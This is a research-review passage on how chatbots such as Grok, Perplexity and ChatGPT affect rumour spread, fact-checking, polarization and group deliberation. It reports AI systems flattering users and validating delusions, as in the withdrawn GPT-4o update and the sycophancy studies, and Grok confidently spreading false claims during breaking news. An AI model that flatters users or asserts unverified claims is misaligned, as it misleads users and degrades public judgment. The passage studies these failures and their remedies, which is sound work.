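In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) report that people asked the two accounts in English to check posts 1,671,841 times between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the accounts, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. The team also had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts.

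| Who rated the posts | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Two professional fact-checkers | 64.0% |
| Perplexity and a fact-checker | 57.7% |
| Grok and a fact-checker | 54.5% |
| Grok and Perplexity (all posts both had rated) | 52.6% |

The bots did worse than the professionals, but the professionals' own rate shows how hard these posts are to judge. Many of the disagreements are mild, as when one rater calls a post false and another isn't sure. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 percent of posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives figures from a later version of the paper, in which the gap nearly closes. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent.

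People who read the answers tend to believe them. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. The bot's name is always visible on X, so the results for named bots are the better guide to what happens there.

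People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. If this continues, each party could end up relying on its own bot. For now the two bots give opposite verdicts on only about one post in seven, so the larger risk is probably that people dismiss a correct answer because of the bot it came from. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, so Republicans often have claims from their own side checked. That could help to slow a rumour, since a correction requested by an ally may be harder to dismiss.

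About half of the posts that people doubt may be true. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the "is this true?" requests that people sent to Grok in January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 percent true. These are Grok's own judgments, but a Perplexity model given a sample of the posts agreed with 84 percent of the "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones that it could assess. A public chatbot can therefore help a cascade spread as well as slow it down, and helping it spread is desirable if the post is, for example, an accurate flood warning.

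Grok often gives readers little evidence for its answers. Only 30 percent of its answers in this sample linked to or named a source. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without evidence.

### Fast answers with small audiences

X also has an older system for correcting posts, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

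Grok responds far faster than Community Notes, with a median time of 59 seconds in Wack and Warren's sample. Of the 29,294 posts that people had asked about, only 3.3 percent ever had a displayed note. Among those, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and only 5.7 percent had a note on display before anyone asked. Contributors had also written 2,981 notes saying that a post was accurate, but X's rules don't allow it to display them.

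Much of the benefit of Grok's speed is lost because people take a long time to ask it questions. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of Grok's replies from spring 2025, along with the posts and questions that prompted them.

| Event | Median time after the post appeared |
|---|---|
| Someone asks Grok to verify it | 6.0 hours |
| Grok answers | Under 3 minutes after the question |
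| A volunteer writes the first note | 10 hours |
| X displays the first note | 21 hours |

The six-hour figure covers all the verification requests in the sample, so the first question about a very popular post probably comes sooner. Even so, a minute's delay in answering matters little compared with the hours that pass before anyone asks.

Few people see a chatbot's answer in a public thread. The median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Bobek and colleagues suggest that these answers work more like a private resource for the person who asked than a public correction.

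During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video that appeared to show a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv got more than 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that people asked Grok about the video 353 times and received 312 answers. If each answer had the median 44 views, the answers had about 13,700 views in total, or 0.2 percent of the video's views. The true figure was probably higher, because a few replies get thousands of views and pull the average above the median, but even ten times as many views would be only 2 percent.

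In the earlier example, each person passes the rumour on to an average of 1.2 others. If reading Grok's answer halves how much someone shares, the answer has to reach a third of the people who hear the rumour to bring the average down to 1. If it reaches 0.2 percent of them, the average falls only to 1.199.

By contrast, everybody who looks at a post can see a note once X displays it, but by then most of the audience may already have seen the post. Suppose the number of people still to see a post halves every three hours. If someone asks Grok about the post after six hours, a quarter of its audience has yet to see it, and that share falls to about 5 percent by the time a note appears 7.3 hours later. The late note in this example reaches a larger share of the audience than Grok's answers to the airport video probably did. But 97 percent of the posts people ask Grok about never get a note.

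These figures may understate Grok's influence in two ways. The people who see an answer are a self-selected part of the post's audience who have opened the replies, and some of them may be about to argue or share. The person who asked can also repeat the answer elsewhere. But someone who stops to ask whether a post is true may have been unlikely to share it anyway.

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. The trade publication Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the programme's earlier trend forward and compared it with what happened after Grok's launch. Requests for notes, notes written, ratings and the number of contributors all fell below the projection within three months. A projection from only three months of data can't rule out other causes, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok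 were less likely to get a helpful note. A decline would also affect Grok, which uses the notes as evidence.

### Breaking news

The airport video shows how much such evidence can matter. Before a note appeared under it, 31 percent of Grok's answers confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Some answers placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. A note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. It cited the note 67 times when saying that the video was fake, though it still occasionally called the footage real.

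Access to reliable news didn't prevent these mistakes. In a similar case, Grok said that an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings appeared real, and cited reports from CBS, CNN and Newsweek. Those outlets had accurately reported that Iran was firing missiles at Israel, which made a fake video of the damage more plausible. Grok did better with a viral claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In all of the more than 170 answers DFRLab examined, Grok said it couldn't verify the claim.

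Inconsistent answers can still be dangerous, even though they don't push everyone in the same direction, because anyone can ask again and share the answer they like. If each answer has a 31 percent chance of confirming the video, and the answers are independent, someone who asks five times has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one confirmation to screenshot. Contradictions may have become rarer since then. In Wack and Warren's sample from 2026, Grok called the same post both true and false for only 233 of 19,042 posts, although most posts in the sample had only one verdict.

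In December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Grok repeatedly misidentified him and described the verified footage of the struggle as an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree, according to The Sun Daily's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI spreads false claims about Australia mass shooting* (2025). Grok also falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries.

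AAP FactCheck's *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* reports that a conspiracy article repeated that last error, quoting Grok's statement that a photo of an injured man, Arsen Ostrovsky, "appears staged or fake" as evidence for its own claims. This brought a new audience to a reply that few people would have seen in the thread. Someone who believes that an attack was staged has a reason to quote only the one answer that supports that belief, so errors may spread further than their share of the answers would suggest.

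Some people create false evidence for chatbots and readers to find. On the day of the Bondi attack, somebody set up a website that falsely named the bystander as Edward Crabtree (Atkinson, 2025, *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*). In September 2026, a self-described parody account posted fake New York Post headlines with captions asking Grok whether the stories were real (Lead Stories, 2026, *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account*). A post like that can spread a false claim while appearing to check it.

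Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, adds two more cases in which Grok confidently spread misinformation. One was the killing of Alex Pretti, whom federal agents shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. The other was the American strikes on Iran, part of a joint attack with Israel that began on 28 February. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that far more manipulated content circulated during that conflict than in earlier ones. Mantzarlis still thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts, but he advises against relying on any single answer about fast-moving news.

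Checking one chatbot's answer against another's doesn't always reveal a mistake, because both can repeat the same false claim. During the 2025 war, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the first such claim appeared, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put it to 11 leading chatbots, and six repeated it as fact. The X accounts of Grok and Perplexity also confirmed it.

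Two tests from 2026 suggest that how well chatbots handle false claims depends largely on timing. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked chatbots 30 questions based on false stories pushed by China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did surprisingly well. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so somebody had usually had time to debunk them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT just before publishing its own articles, and found multiple errors, including footage that chatbots wrongly placed in Iran or Israel.

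Chatbots are thus least reliable early in a rumour, when a mistake does the most damage. Suppose each believer convinces 1.2 more people, and the rumour runs for ten rounds of retelling. A wrong answer that creates one extra believer in the second round leads to about 21 extra believers by the end, counting the first, compared with about two if it comes in the ninth round. A correct answer that stops one person from believing the rumour in the second round prevents just as many, so early answers can still help if they are right often enough. When the evidence is thin, "nobody has confirmed this yet" is usually the better answer, as it was with the Iranian general.

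### Community Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI systems have also written Community Notes on X. Outside developers run the AI accounts, which can propose a note once enough users have flagged a post as possibly misleading. Human volunteers rate these notes as they would any others, and X labels them as AI-written.

X decides which notes to display with a version of the bridging idea from the feed experiments. In simplified form, it models how rater $u$ scores note $n$ as

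$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous this rater tends to be. The rater's position $f_u$ comes from her past ratings and in practice follows left–right politics, while $f_n$ is the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval that neither generosity nor politics explains. X displays the note if $i_n$ is high enough.

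Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate a note, and 90 percent of the left-leaning raters but only 10 percent of the right-leaning raters find it helpful. Overall, 82 percent approve. Under the formula, most of that approval counts as an effect of the note's slant, and its score is 50 percent, the midpoint between the two groups. A note that 70 percent of each group find helpful has less overall approval but scores 70 percent, so it is more likely to appear.

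This rule is good at stopping partisan notes, including those from an AI with a political slant, but it is weaker against mistakes that people on both sides share. If an AI note wrongly says that a real photo of a flood is fake, left-leaning and right-leaning raters may be equally unable to spot the error.

Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) is the most careful field test. Over three months, their system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the human notes about 0.79 on average and the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The AI notes' advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. It was largest for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts containing AI-generated content, which is a drawback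 during a war in which many fake videos circulate.

X nevertheless displayed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their system had to wait until users flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes collected almost twice as many ratings on average, and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When the team recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

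*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, seems to find the opposite. Over seven months, X displayed 18.0 percent of 31,464 AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes. But the study compared notes on different posts, because AI writers respond to posts that many users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. About 18 percent of the human notes said a post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.9 percent. The remaining gap may be due to better notes, better-chosen posts or both.

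AI writers haven't made the process much faster. AI-written notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict, compared with 6.3 hours for human-written notes, because both need ratings from the same volunteers. Most notes of either kind never get enough ratings for a verdict. AI writers can also waste the volunteers' time. In half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, volunteers said that the post didn't need a note, often because it was a joke.

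Seven accounts wrote about three-quarters of the AI notes in Purnell's data, and the public mostly doesn't know who runs them or which models they use. By January 2026, AI notes made up about 18 percent of the helpful notes on X, according to Indicator. An error in one widely used model could therefore appear under many posts at once, with the apparent backing of a crowd.

### One line in the instructions

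X also has an "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok gives readers background on someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited it using 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. They ran each post through a copy of the feature five times and received three short claims each time, or 1,170 in all. Another language model then judged which side each claim supported.

For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, more than half of its claims supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. After adjustment for repeated answers to the same post, Grok supported anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often than it supported posts in favour of abortion rights (plausible range 9 to 38).

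X publishes its instructions to Grok for this feature, which include four guidelines for a good answer. The team removed one guideline at a time and reran the test. One of the four asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid to say what one thinks). Without that guideline, neither the difference in support nor the smaller difference in opposition was statistically significant. It accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Another guideline, which asks for context and backstory only, made the answers more neutral.

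Grok presumably treated support for abortion rights as the mainstream narrative to be challenged, although the line doesn't mention abortion. Google's Gemma had leaned the other way on abortion when the team asked it to improve tweets. The slant of an AI feature therefore depends on its instructions as well as the model, and a company can introduce a slant unintentionally. In the same paper's network model, such a slant can grow as people respond to one another.

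The audit covered 78 posts on one topic. It measured which side the claims supported, but not whether the claims were accurate or changed any reader's mind. The comparison between guidelines is still strong evidence, because the posts and the model stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

An earlier change to the instructions of X's chatbot, Grok, had also affected posts across the platform. In 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in posts where nobody had asked about it. Its maker, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Sun Malaysia. Users could tell something was wrong because the posts were so out of place. A moderate lean in answers about abortion is much harder to notice, since each reader sees only a few explanations and each one may look reasonable. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the lean to a single line of Grok's instructions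 only because X had made them public.

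## Design choices that have been tested

X could probably remove most of the lean in Grok's explanations by deleting one line. Other ways to make a chatbot more stabilizing take more work, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI edited the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the old version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

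The update added a reward for users' thumbs-up clicks, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI blames the combination.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial liked it.

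The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let such problems block a launch even when users like the new model.

That last promise matters because relying on users' approval makes sycophancy harder to fix. Iyer reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy. Suppose a company tests 20 small changes in a year, each of which raises the share of answers that agree too readily by half a percentage point. Users slightly prefer each new version, so the company adopts every change. By the end of the year the share has risen by 10 points, though no single test gave cause for alarm. A rival that rejected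 all 20 changes would have kept the version users liked less each time.

The pressure to flatter users may have a limit, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. But a company that relies on users' approval would stop adding flattery only when users tired of it, which could be well after the flattery had begun to affect their judgment.

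### How sycophantic current models are

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so a model's preference for one of them cancelled out.

| What the user wrote | Average share of "yes" answers |
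|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

Adding "right?" tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less. But a plainly stated preference raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, including those whose agreement fell most after "right?". GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, agreed 28 points less often than usual after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on it".

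Newer models may therefore have learned to resist one kind of leading question without becoming more independent of the user. A company that tests for sycophancy with a fixed list of leading questions could conclude it has solved the problem while its users still get the agreement they want. The measured effect also depends on which neutral question serves as the baseline. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?", "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points instead of 7.

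The one-word answers make the test cheap and easy to score, but people don't ask chatbots for advice that way, and a "no" could also mean that the model declined to choose. The best recent figures for ordinary conversations come from Anthropic, which used a classifier to look for sycophancy when people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to the results quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the classifier found it in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice about relationships made people less willing to apologize.

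### Turning statements into questions

The easiest remedy with good evidence is to change the model's input. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions without clear answers, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that asserted or denied the same claim with varying certainty. Three models responded to all 440 versions, and two AI graders scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

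Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Statements scored higher by 24 percent of the scale, or about 3.6 points, and "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe". (This seems to conflict with Parikh's finding that "maybe?" draws more agreement than "right?". But a model can read "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" as asking only whether Luna might be better, which is easy to affirm.)

Dubois and colleagues then tried three remedies on the statements. The percentages below come from converting their statistical estimates into odds.

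| Remedy | Cut in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Tell the model to rephrase the statement as a question, then answer | 62% |
| Have a second model rephrase it and pass on only the question | 81% |

Parikh's results suggest why the last method worked best. A user can ask a question and still reveal which answer they want, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" A model that does its own rephrasing still has the user's original words in its input, but a model that receives only the rewritten question may have no indication of which answer the user prefers.

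*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models and found that telling them not to be sycophantic sometimes made them more sycophantic. Prompting them to reason through what they would say if the user had assumed the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in most cases.

These experiments measured the models' answers. Two of the three models that Dubois and colleagues tested also graded those answers. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Ask Don't Tell*, acknowledges that the prompts were synthetic and that each conversation lasted one turn. Nobody has checked whether rephrasing changes what users come to believe, or whether it makes a chatbot seem cold to someone who has just written "I believe my marriage is over."

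Users can counter sycophancy themselves by wording their questions neutrally. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) asks open questions "without any hint of preferred response". But people who do this already suspect that the chatbot is flattering them, and most people in a delusional spiral don't suspect it.

### A machine that drafts common ground

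The remedies so far apply to one user at a time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator for groups, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. The process has four steps:

1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
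2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the machine holds a simulated election with those rankings.
3. The group ranks the best drafts and privately criticizes the winner.
4. The machine writes new drafts that take account of the criticism, and the group votes again.

Collecting everyone's reasons before showing anyone the result avoids the main flaw of the restaurant line, where Carol sees Ann's and Bob's choices but not their hints. The simulated election also resembles bridging-based ranking, because a statement that only one side likes tends to lose.

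In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator.

The more relevant result from Tessler and colleagues is that groups were less divided after mediation. The gap between the percentages of a group on the larger and smaller sides of an issue rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person switching to the larger side raises the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five groups. The gap didn't change in another 75 groups, whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

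Opinions drifted towards the majority in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and towards the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 percent, more than the minorities' 29 percent share of the groups, so the drift wasn't simply a result of leaving out dissenters. A false belief that most members share could still gain support this way, because the machine doesn't check facts.

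The team also ran three weekly online sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On some questions, many separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. A shared bias could explain this pattern, but the team found no link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction people moved.

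In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement. The procedure may therefore matter more than the AI, whose advantage is writing a statement in seconds. But each question still took about 15 minutes, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes another study, in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical of AI, so groups could reach common ground without including sceptics.

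Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that AI mediation still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances before it can fulfil its promise in public decisions.

### Slowing a group that agrees too soon

An AI mediator that looks for agreement could make a cascade worse if a group already leans one way. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, reports a pilot in which 16 students discussed Dutch climate policies in groups of four. More students moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the AI summarized common ground than when it introduced viewpoints nobody in the group had expressed. The sample is too small to do much more than justify a larger experiment.

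In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that the others lacked. Each member's own information favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew.

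In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, or argued for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wasn't told the right answer. With this help, 56.5 percent of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it. The rate was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

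A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore come from winning over a last dissenter. But groups that received the AI's messages together also shared more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 out of 6, against 1.7). A push towards agreement alone wouldn't explain that. The AI did three things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of its devil's advocacy. The task also had a correct answer, and a dispute about immigration may not have one.

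### Arguing with a chatbot

An individual can get some of the same benefit from a chatbot that takes the other side. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans practise building counterarguments. GPT-5.1 played an outspoken acquaintance at a party who opened with a provocative remark on a topic such as voting by mail. Some participants defended their own opinion against the chatbot, while others argued for the side they opposed and the chatbot defended their actual view. A comparison group of 58 wrote essays for or against their own view.

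Teachers often assign students the side they disagree with, because this has reduced polarization in classroom debates. With the chatbot, defending one's own side worked better at first. Compared with arguing the other side, it narrowed the gap between how people rated those who agreed and disagreed with them by a further 0.21 standard deviations, and moved their opinions a further 0.20 standard deviations towards the other side.

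The likely reason is that people who defended their own opinion spent the conversation reading good arguments against it, while those who argued the other side read an eloquent case for what they already believed. The people who argued the other side ended up less able to see their opponents' perspective than people who had written the same kind of essay alone. This explanation fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts from an agreeing chatbot made people more extreme.

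The warmer feelings didn't last. When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new issue, their ratings of opponents on that issue didn't show the earlier improvement. People who had argued the other side became slightly better at taking others' perspectives over those two weeks, perhaps because they kept thinking about arguments they had composed themselves. This finding is tentative because the analysis was unplanned and included only ten people from the comparison group. People who defended their own side against the chatbot expressed less support for democratic norms afterward than essay writers did. Many had begun with the highest possible score, which could only stay the same or fall.

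A chatbot can also ask questions instead of taking a side. *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in which a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their position. In the second, people with extreme views became more moderate than those whose chatbot only corrected their grammar. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which are closer than most measures to what people pass on to others. A month later the effects had only partly lasted, and they had hardly spread to other issues.

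Requiring people to consult an AI that encourages reflection can make them more likely to abandon a task. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, gave adults in Britain and the United States a series of decisions that usually reveal biases. Among people with no AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 65 percent of those who had to consult an AI that encouraged reflection and 70 percent of those who had to consult one that simply gave advice. The extra time and effort of using an AI therefore probably put off most of the people who quit, and the request to reflect probably had little additional effect. The AI that encouraged reflection also helped little with most of the biases.

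### Proposals with little or no testing

**Admitting uncertainty in breaking news.** A chatbot is calibrated if the claims it makes with 70 percent confidence prove right 70 percent of the time. Suppose 100 rumours circulate in the hour after an attack. A chatbot that gives a verdict on all of them and is right about 70 gives 30 wrong verdicts. If it judges only the clearest 40 and is right about 36, it gives 4 wrong verdicts. But it also leaves people without an answer on 60 rumours, some of which may be real warnings.

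No experiment in this field has compared a cautious chatbot with a confident one during a crisis. The closest is Costello, Rabb and colleagues' study of the Trump shooting, in which Gemini often urged caution and belief in the conspiracy theory fell. But every participant who debated the theory got the same kind of chatbot. In another experiment, an instruction to use only accurate arguments greatly weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories, but such an instruction doesn't help a model that has no accurate information yet. Current sources help once somebody has checked the claim, as the note on the fake airport video helped Grok.

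**Limiting memory on contested subjects.** Developers could stop a chatbot from using stored information about a user when she asks about an election or a quarrel. The best evidence on the effect of this is the Princeton audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts, which found that turning memory off changed the slant of answers only slightly. The audit didn't measure users' opinions. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests giving users control over personalization but doesn't test the idea. The drawback of limiting memory is that a chatbot would give a disabled user worse advice about a benefits reform if it didn't take her disability into account.

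**Variety across models.** If people consult different chatbots with different errors, the errors partly cancel out in the crowd's average opinion. Lu and colleagues found this in simulations. How much variety helps depends on how similar the models' errors are. If users divide evenly among $n$ models whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error in the crowd's average is the error of a single model multiplied by

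$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

With six models, the crowd's error falls by 59 percent if the models' errors are unrelated, but by only 9 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. There is reason to expect the higher correlation, because Hewitt and colleagues tested models from six companies and found that they had very similar effects on opinion. Using models from more companies may therefore add little variety unless those companies train their models differently. It also lets a user switch chatbots until one agrees with her. Nobody has tested the effect of model variety on a real population.

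**Breaks and resets.** The chat logs suggest that a chatbot's own earlier endorsements of a delusion keep influencing it. If so, starting a new conversation should remove that influence, unless stored memory restores it. No trial seems to have tested whether resets or reminders to take a break change what users believe. A reset discards useful context and could feel like abandonment to someone in distress. Users can also undo a reset by pasting in text from the old conversation.

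### What companies require and measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on much of this. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its models should avoid flattery and treat contested questions from an objective point of view. In October 2025, OpenAI added that they should support people's relationships with others and discourage emotional reliance on the chatbot. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, protect people's ability to reason for themselves and avoid fostering reliance that isn't in their interest. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

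Some of these rules have led to tests. OpenAI promised to check for sycophancy, and said in late 2025 that it would also add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. These tests cover what a model writes in a conversation, but not what users later tell other people or whether millions of users are drifting in the same direction.

Company trials with live users could show more, but OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured approval and usage in a small group. Like the feed experiments, such a trial also misses effects that spread from person to person. A company could measure these effects by releasing an update to some whole towns or workplaces before others, but no company is known to have published such a test.

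The closest thing to a population measure is Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of changes in opinion after chatbot conversations with those in deliberative polls. The changes resembled those in the polls only among people who had discussed the proposals with a chatbot, and not among those who had discussed travel, so the conversations about the proposals probably caused them. A company could run this test on each new model to see which way it shifts public opinion. But the test adds up the effects on separate individuals, so it can't detect a cascade. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to do well on the test, because a model could produce the same changes in opinion by worse means.

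### When calm is the wrong goal

All these measures assume that somebody has decided which cascades to dampen. Suppose a false rumour about a bank and a true warning about contaminated tap water each spread from one believer to an average of 1.2 more people. A chatbot that makes everyone a quarter less likely to pass on alarming news reduces both averages to 0.9, so the rumour and the warning each die out after reaching about ten people.

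Protest is a harder case because facts often can't settle who is right. If a chatbot in 1961 had moved every American towards the midpoint of opinion on segregated buses, it would have narrowed the gap between the two sides partly by weakening support for the Freedom Riders, and this would have counted as a success by most measures of polarization in this field.

Critics have raised similar objections to the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus, and that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such technological fixes can take the politics out of political disputes. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because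 they think the process was fair.

Even the way a mediator counts preferences is a political choice. Suppose four of five people rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement B at 6. A rule that maximizes total approval selects A, by 37 points to 30, while a rule that protects the least satisfied person selects B. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine let researchers choose between these rules.

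The best way to judge a chatbot on factual claims is by its accuracy, not by how calm it leaves people. It should weaken a false rumour about a bank and strengthen a true warning about the water. For disputes about values, a standard based on a fair process, such as deliberative polling, at least doesn't require a company to decide which side should win. But somebody still has to write the briefing material, and a poll that takes a weekend can't guide an answer in the first hour of a riot. Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as X does for Grok, is a more modest safeguard. It would let outsiders see whether a company or government had told the chatbot to reassure people about something they had good reason to fear.

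The table rates the evidence for effects on the people who used each design. No experiment has followed those effects through a wider crowd.

| Property | Expected effect | Strength of evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | Less extreme opinions, more willingness to apologize | Good for short conversations | Users often prefer agreement |
| Turning statements into questions | Less agreement for its own sake | Good for single answers, none for users' beliefs | An extra step, and possibly a colder tone |
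| Arguing against the user | More moderate opinions, warmer feelings towards opponents | Moderate, but the warmth fades | Effort, and some users quit |
| Drafting common ground | Less divided groups | Moderate, mostly from one system | Participants' time, and drift towards the majority |
| Prompting a group to share facts and consider alternatives | Fewer hasty wrong decisions | Moderate, from one experiment | Possible pressure on dissenters |
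| Using only accurate arguments | Less spread of false theories | Good in one experiment | True facts can still mislead when chosen selectively |
| Admitting uncertainty and using current sources | Fewer false reports early in a crisis | No direct test | Slower confirmation of real warnings |
| Limiting memory | Less slant towards the user's side | Weak, with a small effect on answers | Less useful advice |
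| Variety across models | Smaller shared errors | Theory and simulation only | Users can shop for the answer they want |
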